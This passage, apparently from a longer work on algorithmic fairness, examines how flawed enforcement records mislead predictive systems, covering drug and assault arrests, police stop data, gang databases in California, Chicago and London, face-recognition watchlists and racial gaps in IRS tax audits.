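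*Drug Use, Drug Possession Arrests, and the Question of Race* (Beckett, Nyrop and colleagues, 2005) describes a second source, direct observation of drug sales. An ethnographer and two assistants, who all worked with local drug users, watched two outdoor markets for 100 hours and noted the race of buyers and sellers. In the mostly white Capitol Hill market, they saw 394 transactions in 40 hours, which contradicts the police view that drug sales there were hard to observe.

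*Race, Place, and Drug Enforcement* (Engel, Smith and Cullen, 2012) re-examined the Seattle arrests using residents' calls to the police about drugs and reports of crime. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Michael Smith*, a summary of this work, reports that Black people were about 1.5 times less likely than white people to be arrested citywide, and about equally likely downtown. These ratios cannot be per resident, since 53 per cent of the people arrested on drug charges were Black, and make sense only relative to some measure of reported drug activity. The summary attributes the disparities more to location than to bias.

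Beckett had also considered calls and crime rates, but found that they did not explain the pattern of arrests. The two sides disagree about the facts, but their benchmarks also measure different things. Calls show where residents noticed drug dealing and chose to complain about it, usually in the street. If arrests matched the calls, that would suggest police were responding to complaints, but the arrests could still be a biased record of who delivers drugs, because someone who sells from a flat generates few complaints. A department accused of discrimination may care most about the calls, but someone training a model to predict drug dealing needs the buyers' accounts or similar evidence.

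### Violent crime, described by victims

Victims of assault or robbery often see the offender and can describe them to the police before any arrest, so researchers can use these descriptions to measure which offenders the police go on to arrest. Fogliato and colleagues did this in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, which covers about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, and police had recorded both as either Black or White.

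White offenders were arrested in 56 per cent of incidents, compared with 42 per cent for Black offenders. The gap was large for robbery (36 against 19 per cent), aggravated assault (62 against 44) and simple assault (57 against 43), but small for murder (73 against 67) and rape (27 against 25). This is evidence that arrest records do not always exaggerate Black people's share of crime.

Most of the gap in arrest rates between Black and White offenders comes from differences between police forces. In Memphis, Tennessee, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 per cent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54 per cent led to an arrest, and 57 per cent of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates.

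Suppose Memphis and Nashville each have 1,000 assaults. Each city arrests Black and White offenders at the same rate, but Nashville's rate is higher. Memphis would arrest 231 of its 890 Black offenders and Nashville 308 of its 570, or 37 per cent across the two cities. The same calculation gives 48 per cent for White offenders, a gap of 11 points, although neither city treats the groups differently. A model trained on arrests from both cities would underestimate the risk of assault by people like those in Memphis, most of whom are Black.

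The researchers offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with more Black offenders. Most violence is between people of the same race, so the victims there are more likely to be Black, and police may put less effort into crimes against them. Or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Under either explanation, the missing arrests are a sign that victims in those places get less protection, but in the data the missing arrests make offenders look less dangerous.

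A smaller gap remained within many police forces. In a regression that accounted for the victim, the circumstances and the police force, the odds of arrest were about 27 per cent higher for White offenders for robbery, but only 3 or 4 per cent higher for assaults. These estimates changed, and sometimes reversed, with the mix of cases. When the victim was White, White offenders were typically more likely to be arrested, but this difference shrank or reversed when the victim was Black. Fogliato and colleagues therefore warn against treating any one figure as the effect of race.

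This benchmark covers only crimes that reached the police, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent offences. A national household survey avoids that problem by asking people directly about crimes against them. Earlier researchers found that the racial mix of offenders described in the survey roughly matched that of people arrested for violence, so some regard violent arrests as a nearly unbiased record. However, opposite errors in different places can cancel out in a national comparison.

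### People whom police see but do not stop

Many studies have no measure of what people did apart from police records, so they look for bias in what police do after a stop. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) shows that this approach can fail if officers discriminate when choosing whom to stop, because the stops of Black and white people are then no longer comparable.

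Suppose officers see 200 Black people and 200 white people, and half of each group is in a situation that looks serious. They stop everyone in a serious situation. In minor situations, they stop all the Black people and none of the white people. They use force against 24 of the Black people and 20 of the white people in serious situations, and against 4 of the Black people in minor ones.

Officers used force against 14 per cent of the Black people they saw and 10 per cent of the white people. The stop records make the police appear gentler with Black people, because they show force in 28 of 200 stops of Black people (14 per cent) and 20 of 100 stops of white people (20 per cent). Needless stops of Black people, few of which led to force, lowered the rate for Black people in the records.

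Knox and colleagues show that the usual methods can severely underestimate racial bias or hide it completely. Their alternative gives a range of possible values rather than a single estimate. One of its inputs, a number for how biased the initial stops were, has to come from a separate analysis, as their *Corrigendum* explains.

Gaebler, Cai and others argued that such worries "may be misplaced". They said researchers can measure bias in a later decision if the file contains enough information about each case. In the example, if the file recorded which situations were serious, researchers could see that officers used force in 24 per cent of serious stops of Black people and 20 per cent of serious stops of white people. Knox and colleagues disputed the argument in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020). In practice, the method depends heavily on whether officers describe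 situations completely and honestly.

Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026) add that, even if stops are fair, researchers can read a gap in the use of force as discrimination only if they also assume that every encounter in the same patrol context is equally likely to involve a minority civilian. If officers happen to meet more Black people in encounters that are tense for other reasons, the records will show a gap that race did not cause.

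Differences between officers can partly replace an outside benchmark. *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force* (Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst, 2025) compares officers in Chicago and Seattle who make many arrests with those who make few, and uses the differences to estimate who was at risk of arrest. Black people made up 56 per cent of those arrested but only about 49 per cent of those at risk. Dividing the same incidents of force by the number of people at risk instead of the number arrested would raise the ratio of Black people's rate of force to everyone else's by about a third.

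### Why hit rates can mislead

Searches seem to offer a benchmark because an officer either finds contraband or doesn't. The share of searches that find something is the *hit rate*. If searches of Black drivers have a lower hit rate, the usual inference is that officers search them on weaker evidence than other drivers. But hit rates can suggest this difference when it doesn't exist, or fail to show it when it does.

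In each of the two examples below, police stop 200 drivers from each group. Officers judge every driver's risk correctly and search anyone whose risk reaches a certain threshold.

| | Drivers' risk of carrying contraband | Bar for a search | Drivers searched | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, white drivers | 100 at 60%, 100 at 10% | 20% | 100 | 60% |
| Example 1, Black drivers | 100 at 60%, 100 at 30% | 20% | 200 | 45% |
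| Example 2, white drivers | 100 at 45%, 100 at 30% | 40% | 100 | 45% |
| Example 2, Black drivers | 100 at 60%, 100 at 30% | 20% | 200 | 45% |

In example 1, officers apply the same search threshold to everyone, but the hit rates differ. In example 2, they search Black drivers with a 30 per cent risk but not white drivers with the same risk, yet the hit rates are equal.

The hit rate is an average over everyone searched, including people whose risk is far above the threshold for a search. Discrimination concerns the people near that threshold, whom an officer only just decides to search or let go. Statisticians call this mismatch *infra-marginality*, and it arises whenever risk is distributed differently within the groups being compared. The Texas troopers' equal hit rates for Black, Hispanic and white drivers therefore do not prove equal treatment.

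Pierson and colleagues used the search rate and the hit rate together to estimate how much suspicion officers required before searching a driver. They found evidence that officers required less suspicion to search Black and Hispanic drivers than white drivers. Using both rates is more informative than using either alone, but it still requires an assumption about how risk is distributed within each group, which nobody can check for the drivers whom officers didn't search.

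A model trained on search results learns the average risk among people who were searched, but a department deciding whether to search more or fewer people needs to know the risk among those near the threshold for being searched.

### Records that are false or come from unlawful policing

All these comparisons depend on officers having filled in police files honestly, and some of the entries are inconsistent. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* tracked drivers whom state patrols in Arizona, Colorado and Texas had stopped more than once. Officers had recorded 9 per cent of these drivers as different races at different stops, usually Hispanic at one and white at another. They were more likely to record the same driver as Hispanic in counties with larger Hispanic populations. An audit that relies on the recorded race will therefore contain errors that vary by place.

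Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, studied 13 US jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing systems while under official investigation, or under court-supervised agreements, for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal police practices. They concluded that data from such practices had gone directly into Chicago's system. They judged the risk of this to be extremely high in New Orleans, but too little information was public to tell whether it had happened in Maricopa County, Arizona.

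The study relied on documents, so it shows that data collection overlapped with unlawful policing, but not how much this changed the predictions. However, if an officer plants drugs, the arrest is for an offence that did not happen, and reweighting the records cannot correct that.

It can be hard to establish that records are false, as in Connecticut, where the state collects data on traffic stops to detect racial profiling. In 2023, auditors from the Connecticut Racial Profiling Prohibition Project compared the tickets that state troopers had reported to this database from 2014 to 2021 with the court system's own records, and many had no match. The auditors found a high likelihood that at least 25,966 records were false, and these disproportionately listed drivers as white. Invented tickets for white drivers would make a force's stops look fairer than they were.

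An independent investigation led by Deirdre Daly, a former US attorney, revised that conclusion in 2024. It found that most of the troopers the audit had identified had not deliberately falsified records, and it attributed much of the mismatch to error and poor record-keeping. It referred only a small number of officers for further investigation.

Daly's findings matter for discipline, but they do not make the database accurate. They also show that the audit's method cannot distinguish an invented stop from a real stop with a mistyped number, because both appear as records without a match. The court's file can also contain mistakes, so when the two administrative records disagree, it takes further evidence to show which one is wrong.

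### Why one correction would not suit every record

Enforcement records can overstate a group's offending for one offence and understate it for another, so builders can't correct their models by subtracting a fixed amount from that group's scores. Tickets overstate minority drivers' speeding in Florida, and drug arrests overstated Black people's share of dealing in Seattle, but assault arrests in Tennessee understate Black people's share of assaults. Lowering Black people's scores would make forecasts more accurate for the first two offences and less accurate for the third.

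The bias also varies among people with the same kind of record. Rape leads to arrest much less often than aggravated assault, so a forecast of rearrest can make a sex offender look safer than someone equally likely to commit an assault. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on a small group of people who commit more than 100 crimes a year and are unlikely to be arrested for any one crime. These people's arrest records understate both their past offending and their future risk.

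Many risk scores combine all these offences into a single label, "any new arrest". Errors in opposite directions can then cancel out in a group's average, so the score looks unbiased by race even though the errors remain for each person. The score will tend to be too high for someone who sells crack on a heavily policed street and too low for someone who commits assaults in a city where police make few arrests.

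Separate models for each offence and police force would avoid some of this averaging, but most places lack the data to build them. They would also still need a local benchmark. The same label can also change meaning over time in one place. Pierson and colleagues found that after Washington and Colorado legalised recreational marijuana, searches and misdemeanours fell for every racial group, although the gap between the groups remained. A model trained on the earlier records would have kept forecasting offences that were no longer crimes.

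## Auditing the list: gang databases and face recognition

Some systems search for people whom an institution has already put on a *target list*, such as a gang database or a face-recognition watchlist. They make no forecasts. An officer types in a name, or the system compares faces passing a camera with stored photographs, and it returns a match or nothing.

Researchers can count the two kinds of error in such a system separately. Matching a passer-by to somebody else on the list is a capability error, and so is missing somebody who is on it. Correctly matching a person who should not be on the list is a target-specification error. Better matching reduces only the capability errors.

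Matching is nearly solved in gang databases. A search by name finds exactly the people on file, except when names are shared or mistyped. The remaining question is whether those people (Y′) are the ones the police need to find (Y).

### California: entries without evidence

CalGang is a database that police forces across California share. In *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016), the California State Auditor reported that the database listed more than 150,000 people in November 2015. About 65 per cent were Hispanic and 21 per cent were Black.

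An officer generally had to record two of ten criteria to list someone as a gang member. The most common were admitting membership (58 per cent of first entries), being seen with documented gang members (44 per cent) and having gang tattoos (43 per cent). Others included wearing "gang dress" and spending time in gang areas. A teenager who lived on the same street as gang members could therefore meet two criteria without committing an offence.

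The auditors chose 100 people, 25 from each of four agencies, and compared their entries with the arrest reports and field notes behind them. For 13 people, the agencies could not justify the listing. Of the 563 criteria recorded for the 100 people, 131 (23 per cent) lacked support.

Some of the unsupported entries contradicted the paperwork. In Sonoma County, an officer listed a man partly because he had supposedly admitted membership during a jail interview. The interview record showed that he had denied being a current member and had asked not to be housed with that gang. The agencies also failed to support 29 of 70 entries for gang-related arrests, and in nine of those the auditors found no arrest at all. When they questioned an entry based on illegal ammunition, a Sonoma official replied that "possession of ammunition by a gang member is a gang crime", which assumes the membership that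 the entry was supposed to help establish.

A computer search of the whole database found 42 people who were supposedly less than a year old when police listed them, 28 of them for "admitting to being gang members". Records were meant to expire after five years without new evidence, but more than 250 had expiry dates over a century away.

The CalGang auditors looked for paperwork, and they accepted an officer's written statement that a tattoo or an outfit was gang-related. A person with a complete file might therefore never have joined a gang, while some of the 13 per cent might have been members with poor files. The 13 per cent figure measures mistakes in recording Y′, not how many people on CalGang had nothing to do with gangs. The audit did not test whether the ten criteria identify people involved in gang crime.

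The auditors found at least four appeal cases that cited CalGang in support of expert opinions, and three agencies that used it to screen people for jobs or military service. CalGang's own policy prohibited both uses. Yet police told the auditors that a listing had little effect on anyone, because the database only directs investigators to other documents. The agencies defended the database as a way for investigators to see what officers elsewhere in the state have recorded about a suspect.

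A 2017 California law put the state's justice department in charge of CalGang. In 2020, prosecutors charged three Los Angeles officers with falsifying records, and more than 20 others were under investigation, according to LAist (2020). The state's attorney general then blocked access to every entry from the Los Angeles police, which made up nearly a quarter of the almost 80,000 names.

Under regulations adopted later that year, adults' records expire after five years and minors' after three, unless further contact with police shows that the person still meets the criteria. Removal therefore depends partly on how often police stop someone. Being listed could lead to more stops, and the notes from those stops could renew the listing.

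Even so, the database has shrunk quickly. The California Department of Justice counted 24,031 records in September 2022 and 9,948 in September 2025. In the last of those years, agencies added 1,982 records and 5,650 expired. More than 100 listed gangs also failed their audits, and when a gang fails, the department requires agencies to remove its members too.

### Chicago: entries that nobody can check

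Chicago's "gang database" was at least 18 separate forms and record systems. One of the largest was the set of Gang Arrest Cards, which officers filled in when they arrested someone they believed to be a gang member. In *OIG Finds a Lack of Controls and Procedural Fairness Protections*, the Chicago Office of Inspector General counted 134,242 people on these cards over 20 years. Black and Latino people made up 95 per cent of them, and more than half of the cards came from 13 of the city's 77 community areas.

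About 11 per cent of the people listed had no gang named on their record, and 12 per cent had no reason given for the designation, according to the Community Commission for Public Safety and Accountability's *Meeting Minutes* (2023). The city had no process for telling people they were listed, hearing appeals or removing old entries. Police first labelled one person a gang member at the age of nine, and the label remained for 19 years, as WTTW News reported in *Gang Database ‘Strains Police-Community Relations’ City Watchdog Says* (2019).

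California's auditors could check stated reasons against documents, but nobody can calculate an error rate for the Chicago entries where officers gave no reason. Members of the Chicago police department also told the inspector general's staff that gang information often became outdated as soon as somebody recorded it. The department shared its records with more than 500 outside agencies, including immigration authorities.

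The department accepted the findings but kept the data. Its superintendent, Eddie Johnson, wrote that gang information was "a vital part of CPD's anti-violence efforts", in a letter quoted in Route Fifty's *Chicago’s inspector general finds the city’s gang database is riddled with errors* (2019). In *Follow-Up Inquiry on CPD’s “Gang Database”* (2021), the inspector general's office found that the department had made minimal progress on a promised replacement and had still not explained how the new system would stay more accurate than the old one.

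In September 2023, the civilian commission voted 5–0 to require formal policies for all gang data and to give itself the power to approve new ones. Its president, Anthony Driver, said that his father had been on the list even though he had never been involved with gangs.

### London: offenders and victims on one list

The Metropolitan Police created the Gangs Matrix after the 2011 riots. It ranked people as red, amber or green according to the harm they were thought likely to cause. Officers needed at least two corroborating pieces of intelligence to add a name, according to Police Professional's *MPS defends life-saving gang database*. The list peaked at 3,881 people in August 2017.

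The force wanted to identify both likely perpetrators and likely victims of gang violence, so one label stood for two different true outcomes. A youth worker may want to help both groups, but an officer deciding whom to search, or a landlord deciding whom to evict, needs to know which is which. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, investigated in 2018. Its *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix* explains that the database had a valid purpose, but that the police used it unlawfully, sharing it too widely and failing to distinguish properly between victims and offenders. Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says Metropolitan Police have complied with Gangs Matrix enforcement notice* reports that some boroughs also kept informal lists of people they had removed from the database, and continued to monitor them.

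Whether the list's racial make-up was wrong depends partly on which group it is compared with. Amnesty International's *Inside the matrix* (2018) found that 78 per cent of the people listed were Black, compared with 27 per cent of those police held responsible for serious youth violence. The *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2022) by MOPAC, the mayor's policing office, found a smaller gap for more serious violence. About 74 per cent of suspects and victims in cases involving a threat to life were Black males, although there were few such cases.

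MOPAC also modelled what predicted a person's inclusion. Offending history was the strongest predictor, but ethnicity remained a significant one. All these comparisons rely on police records of offending, which may be biased.

In December 2021, 65 per cent of those listed were in the green band, the lowest of the three. This does not prove police had listed them wrongly, since some may have been potential victims and others may have stopped offending because of police attention. But a force that treats everyone on such a list as dangerous will be wrong about many of them.

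In 2021, police linked gangs to 81 per cent of the London shootings in which someone was hit. The Mayor of London's *Mayor publishes Gangs Matrix review* (2018) reported that listing people reduced both their offending and their chances of becoming victims, and that the fall in offending lasted after removal. A fall alone would be weak evidence that listing works, because police tend to add people when their offending has recently been high, and many young offenders offend less as they get older anyway. A convincing test would compare listed people with similar people whom police did not list.

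The Metropolitan Police removed 374 people from the Gangs Matrix to comply with the regulator's enforcement notice. It removed more than 1,100 others in 2022, shortly before a court was due to hear a challenge to the list, according to Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix*. According to *Escaping the Matrix* (Ffrench and Whitfield, 2024), the police conceded in the settlement that the Matrix had breached the right to private life, but not that it was racially discriminatory.

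The Matrix closed in February 2024. Its replacement, the Violence Harm Assessment, scores people on particular offences and limits how long they stay listed. Ffrench and Whitfield, whose organisations campaigned against the Matrix, report that in May 2024, 67 per cent of the people on the new list were Black.

### Smaller lists with much the same make-up

In California and London, the authorities removed many names, but the racial make-up of the lists hardly changed.

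| | Earlier size and make-up | Later size and make-up |
|---|---|---|
| CalGang | More than 150,000 people in 2015: 65% Hispanic, 21% Black | 9,948 records in 2025: 71% Hispanic, 21% Black |
| Gangs Matrix | 3,783 people in October 2017: 78% Black | 1,933 people in December 2021: 80% Black |

A shorter list exposes fewer people to wrongful attention. But deleting old or low-risk entries does not correct a bias in who gets added, so a list can shrink without becoming more representative of the people it is meant to identify. The stable percentages do not show whether there was a bias, because we would also expect them if the original make-up had been right. In London, the Black share of new entries fell from 83 per cent in 2019 to 73 per cent in 2021, but too few people were added to change the overall figure.

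### From names to faces

Live face recognition adds a matching problem that a name search mostly avoids. Software converts each face that passes a camera into a list of numbers and compares it with the numbers for every photograph on a watchlist. If two faces are similar enough, the system alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. Raising the similarity threshold reduces false alerts but makes the system miss more people on the list.

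Laboratories can measure these errors well because they know who is in each test photograph. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for some demographic groups than for others. The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the software used by police in London and South Wales in 2023. It found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups at the threshold police normally used, but at lower thresholds Black people had more false alerts than other groups.

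The British test also shows how including the wrong people on a watchlist can increase false matches. With 1,000 people on the list, the system falsely flagged about one passer-by in 60,000. With 10,000 people, it falsely flagged about one in 6,000, because it compared each face with ten times as many people. Removing people who don't belong on a watchlist therefore reduces both target-specification errors and capability errors.

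Neither laboratory could test whether police had put the right people on a list. The Court of Appeal in England did consider that question. It ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because the force's policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras.

The gang audits don't provide an error rate for face-recognition watchlists, because the auditors examined different lists. A watchlist of people with outstanding court warrants should have a much smaller target-specification error, because a court has either issued a warrant or it hasn't. Such a watchlist can still include people whose warrants have been cancelled. A watchlist based on suspected gang membership would carry over the problems the auditors found in California, Chicago and London.

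### A hypothetical example: a tenfold better camera

The numbers in this example are invented. A city's cameras scan a million passers-by who are not on its watchlist and falsely match one in 10,000 of them. They also correctly identify 200 people who are on the list, but 20 per cent of those people should not be on it. Police stop everyone the system flags.

The city then buys software that makes a tenth as many false matches and still finds the same people on the list. Because the system works so well, the city later uses it five times as much, with the same list and similar crowds.

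| | Old software | New software | New software, five times the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops caused by false matches | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Stops of people wrongly listed | 40 | 40 | 200 |
| All wrongful stops | 140 | 50 | 250 |
| Share of wrongful stops caused by the list | 29% | 80% | 80% |
| Stops of people correctly listed | 160 | 160 | 800 |

The new software is better if the city uses it no more than it used the old software. Wrongful stops then fall from 140 to 50, although the list now causes most of those that remain. If the city uses the new software five times as much, wrongful stops rise to 250.

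The general formula is

wrongful stops = k × (Nf + Mq)

Here N is the number of unlisted people scanned, f is the false-match rate, M is the number of correct matches, q is the share of those matches that involve wrongly listed people, and k is the city's level of use as a multiple of the original level. With the new software, wrongful stops exceed the original number once k is above 140/50, or 2.8. Even if the software made no false matches, wrongful stops would exceed the original number once k passed 140/40, or 3.5.

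Police could fairly reply that the wider use also leads to 800 stops of people they are right to look for, instead of 160, and that the chance that a stop is wrongful has fallen from 47 to 24 per cent. The extra stops may prevent more harm than they cause if the people on the list are dangerous, but that is less likely if many are wanted for minor matters. The false-match rate alone is not enough to determine which is the case.

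Some wrongful stops do more harm than others. An officer can often correct a false match within minutes by checking the person's identity. If the person was wrongly listed, however, the same check confirms the match, so the officer has no obvious reason to doubt it, and the person may be stopped again at the next camera. Being listed can also cause harm beyond police stops. Ffrench and Whitfield recount an Amnesty case in which a young man lost a college place after the college learned that police had listed him as involved in a gang.

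The totals also depend on where the city puts its cameras. If most are in one district, its residents will get most of the false matches, even if the software is equally accurate for every group. Wrongly listed residents will also be found more often than wrongly listed people elsewhere.

To estimate q, a city could draw names from its watchlist at random and investigate whether each person should be there. It would need evidence beyond the officer's original note, though California's auditors generally accepted that note when they found it. The court's current records might be enough to check a list of court warrants, but to check a list of gang members, the city would first have to decide what counts as membership and whether membership alone is a good enough reason to stop someone.

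## Tax audits: testing the target with perfect knowledge

US tax returns already get the kind of random check that a city could make of its watchlist. Alongside its ordinary audits, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) picks some returns at random each year, and examiners check them almost line by line. These audits show how much tax people underreport, including on returns that didn't look suspicious.

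*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014 and 780,627 ordinary audits of returns for 2014. The random audits avoid the selective-labels problem that ordinary audits have. With both, the researchers could compare the people the IRS chose with the people it would have chosen if it had known exactly how much each person owed.

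Examiners can miss things even in a random audit. Earlier research suggests that this happens mainly with people who have the highest incomes, so the results are more accurate for low-paid workers than for wealthy investors.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so the researchers used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability, b, that the taxpayer was Black. They calculated the racial gap in audit rates in two ways. One method counts each taxpayer in both groups, with weight b in the Black group and 1 − b in the non-Black group, so someone with a b of 0.7 has weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The other fits a straight line relating audit rates to b and takes the difference between the line's values at b = 1 and b = 0.

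Neither method is exact. Let A be 1 if the IRS audits someone and 0 otherwise, and let B be 1 if the person is Black and 0 otherwise. In a large sample,

weighted estimate = true gap − E[Cov(A, B | b)] / Var(B)

straight-line estimate = true gap + E[Cov(A, b | B)] / Var(b)

The covariance in the weighted estimate is positive if, among people with the same b, Black taxpayers face more audits than others. The covariance in the straight-line estimate is positive if, among people of the same race, those with a higher b face more audits. If both are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates. To check, the researchers matched about 2.5 million returns to North Carolina voter records, which list self-reported race. Both covariances were positive, for taxpayers as a whole and for the low-income group the study later examined.

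On the weighted estimate, the IRS audited 1.24 per cent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The straight-line estimate puts the gap at 1.34 points. The two estimates imply that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

Much of the gap comes from audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a refundable credit that supplements wages. Someone who owes no tax receives it as a payment, which in 2014 was worth up to $6,143 for a family with three or more children. Claimants are audited more than other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim, but in the study's main breakdown their higher rate of claiming explains only about a fifth of the overall gap. Most of the rest arises among claimants, where the IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others.

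Computers choose most of these returns, and race is not one of their inputs. The amount of unpaid tax doesn't explain the difference either. Elzayn and colleagues sorted claimants by how much they had underreported and found that the IRS had audited Black claimants more often at every level.

### The oracle test

Public documents describe the Dependent Database, the main program that selects EITC returns for audit, as a search for people who claim refundable credits they are not entitled to. That target is narrower than unpaid tax, because people can also underreport by hiding income or inventing deductions. The gap could therefore come from poor prediction of credit overclaims, or from the decision to look for overclaims rather than all unpaid tax.

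An oracle test can separate the two explanations. The researchers treated the randomly audited EITC returns as if they were the whole population of claimants. They ranked these returns by the amount of overclaimed credit that examiners had found, then simulated auditing the top 1.45 per cent, which is the real audit rate for claimants. No working system could do this, but the ranking contains no prediction errors, so any gap that remains must have another cause.

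They repeated the exercise with total underreporting as the target. For each target, they also trained an ordinary model, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It used largely the same information the IRS has when it selects returns. The table gives the weighted estimates.

| How the returns are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, non-Black claimants | Gap |
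|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% | 1.96 points |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | 1.75 points |
| Oracle for credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | 1.08 points |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | −1.26 points |
| Oracle for total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | −0.89 points |

Perfect prediction of the existing target, credit overclaims, narrows the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black claimants from 1.75 points to 1.08. Greater accuracy cannot remove the remaining gap because the predictions are already perfect. Changing the target to total underreporting, still with perfect prediction, moves the gap from 1.08 points to −0.89. The IRS would then audit non-Black claimants at more than twice the rate of Black claimants.

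Changing the target moves the gap more than perfecting the predictions does, whichever change comes first. If the predictions improve first, they account for 0.67 points of the total 2.64-point change, and the new target accounts for 1.97. If the IRS changed its target first and kept using ordinary predictions, the gap would move by 3.01 points, from 1.75 to −1.26, and perfect prediction would then move it 0.37 points back towards zero.

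The oracle removes all capability error, but it also removes the uncertainty that would remain even with the best possible model, which cannot distinguish two returns that look identical on file. The 0.67 points are therefore not a forecast of what a better model could achieve.

The IRS's selection methods are confidential, so the test also relies on a stand-in for them. The stand-in seems reasonable, because the model that predicts overclaims produces a gap close to the actual one, and real audits correlate much more strongly with predicted overclaims than with predicted total underreporting. The straight-line estimates show the same pattern, with a gap of 2.6 points for predicted overclaims, 1.7 for the overclaims oracle and −1.3 for the oracle that targets total underreporting.

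### Why the two targets select different people

An overclaimed credit usually involves a child. To claim a child for the EITC, a taxpayer must be related to the child in one of several specified ways and live with them for more than half the year. Of the returns that the overclaims oracle selected, 80 per cent wrongly claimed a dependent and 27 per cent underreported business income. Of those selected by the oracle that targets total underreporting, 27 per cent wrongly claimed a dependent and 86 per cent underreported business income.

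On the weighted estimates, about 27 per cent of Black claimants wrongly claimed a dependent, compared with 16 per cent of others. Elzayn and colleagues did not study why, but they suggest the credit's rules contribute. A person generally cannot claim the child of a live-in partner they are not married to, even if they help support the child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans.

Some people with fairly high incomes report so little business income that they appear to qualify for the EITC. Non-Black claimants were about four times as likely as Black claimants to be in the top 1 per cent for underreported business income. The maximum credit limits how much anyone can overclaim, but hidden income has no such limit, so returns with very large amounts of it rank first when the target is total underreporting.

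The result depends partly on how few returns the IRS audits. Black claimants tend to underreport more than other claimants across most of the range, and only the very largest amounts come disproportionately from non-Black claimants. The total-underreporting oracle selected Black claimants at a lower rate at every audit rate the researchers tried, from 0.1 to 3 per cent, but this might not hold if the IRS audited a much larger share of returns.

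The choice of target also affects how much unpaid tax the audits find. The overclaims oracle, which had perfect knowledge of the narrower target, selected returns with average underreporting of $9,595. The ordinary model that predicted total underreporting was imperfect, but the returns it selected averaged slightly more, at $10,164.

Some of the remaining prediction mistakes come from gaps in birth records. The IRS uses these records to check whether a taxpayer can claim a child, and the records of children claimed by Black taxpayers are much more likely to lack the father's identity. The Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) lists missing data as one of the drivers of bias that the IRS has identified. Filling in these records should improve the predictions, but it would not change which kind of error the IRS looks for.

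### Fewer fruitless audits, less money

A target can also be wrong because it ignores the size of an error. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, used random audits from the same years to study taxpayers at all income levels. They trained several models on three-quarters of the audits and tested them on the rest. Each model selected the 0.644 per cent of taxpayers with the highest scores, matching the average audit rate in those years of about 1.1 million audits a year.

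Some models were classifiers, which predicted whether someone had underreported their tax by more than $200. One used linear discriminant analysis, a simple method that approximates what the IRS has historically used. Another was a random forest, which can pick up more complicated patterns. The researchers also trained a random forest to predict the *amount* underreported.

| Model | Fruitless audits | Unpaid tax found | Cost of audits |
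|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 12.8% | $6.07bn | $0.21bn |
| Random forest, chance of an error | 3.5% | $3.05bn | $0.08bn |
| Random forest, amount of the error | 23.3% | $10.22bn | $0.50bn |
| Oracle for amounts | 0% | $29.40bn | $0.33bn |

The more flexible classifier was clearly better at finding people who had underreported, cutting fruitless audits from 12.8 to 3.5 per cent. But it found only half as much unpaid tax as the simple classifier, and it selected nobody from the top fifth of earners. The simple classifier had selected people for audit more often as their income rose, roughly as the oracle did.

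Suppose one tax return has a 95 per cent chance of containing a $1,000 error, and another has a 50 per cent chance of containing a $20,000 error. A classifier ranks the first return higher because an error is more likely, although auditing the second would find $10,000 on average. Black and colleagues suggest that this happens in the real data because high earners' errors are harder to predict. If so, a classifier that gets better at spotting near-certain errors will select more people on lower and middle incomes, whose errors are smaller.

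Predicting the amount of unpaid tax more than tripled what the random forest found and moved audits towards high earners. It also led to more fruitless audits, 23.3 per cent of the total, which burden people who have done nothing wrong. Predicting the amount more accurately would still be valuable, since the oracle found almost three times as much unpaid tax as the random forest.

The researchers also tried to correct the random-forest classifier with fairness rules, without changing its target. When they required it to catch the same share of people who had underreported in each income group, the unpaid tax it found fell to $0.69bn, and it still selected too few top earners. When they instead required that audit rates never fall as income rises, the amount found dropped much less, to $3.00bn, but the classifier audited everyone from the fourth income decile upwards at the same rate.

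All the models were trained on random audits, so past enforcement had not affected which taxpayers' errors appeared in the data. The chosen objective, rather than biased records, caused the drop in unpaid tax found. It also caused the reversal in the EITC simulations, where the researchers changed the label but kept the same taxpayers, as others have done with medical records. A tax authority could therefore collect perfectly representative data and still train a model that selects the wrong people for audit.

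Elzayn and colleagues found that the racial gap among EITC claimants depended on which kinds of error counted, not on whether the model predicted the chance of an error or its amount.

### The case for auditing credits

Audits of credit claims are cheap. An EITC audit costs the IRS an average of $23.09 in examiners' time if the return has little or no business income, and $369.70 if it has a substantial amount. Most are done by mail and cover only a few items. The IRS says limited resources have forced it to put more effort into simple audits of this kind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race*.

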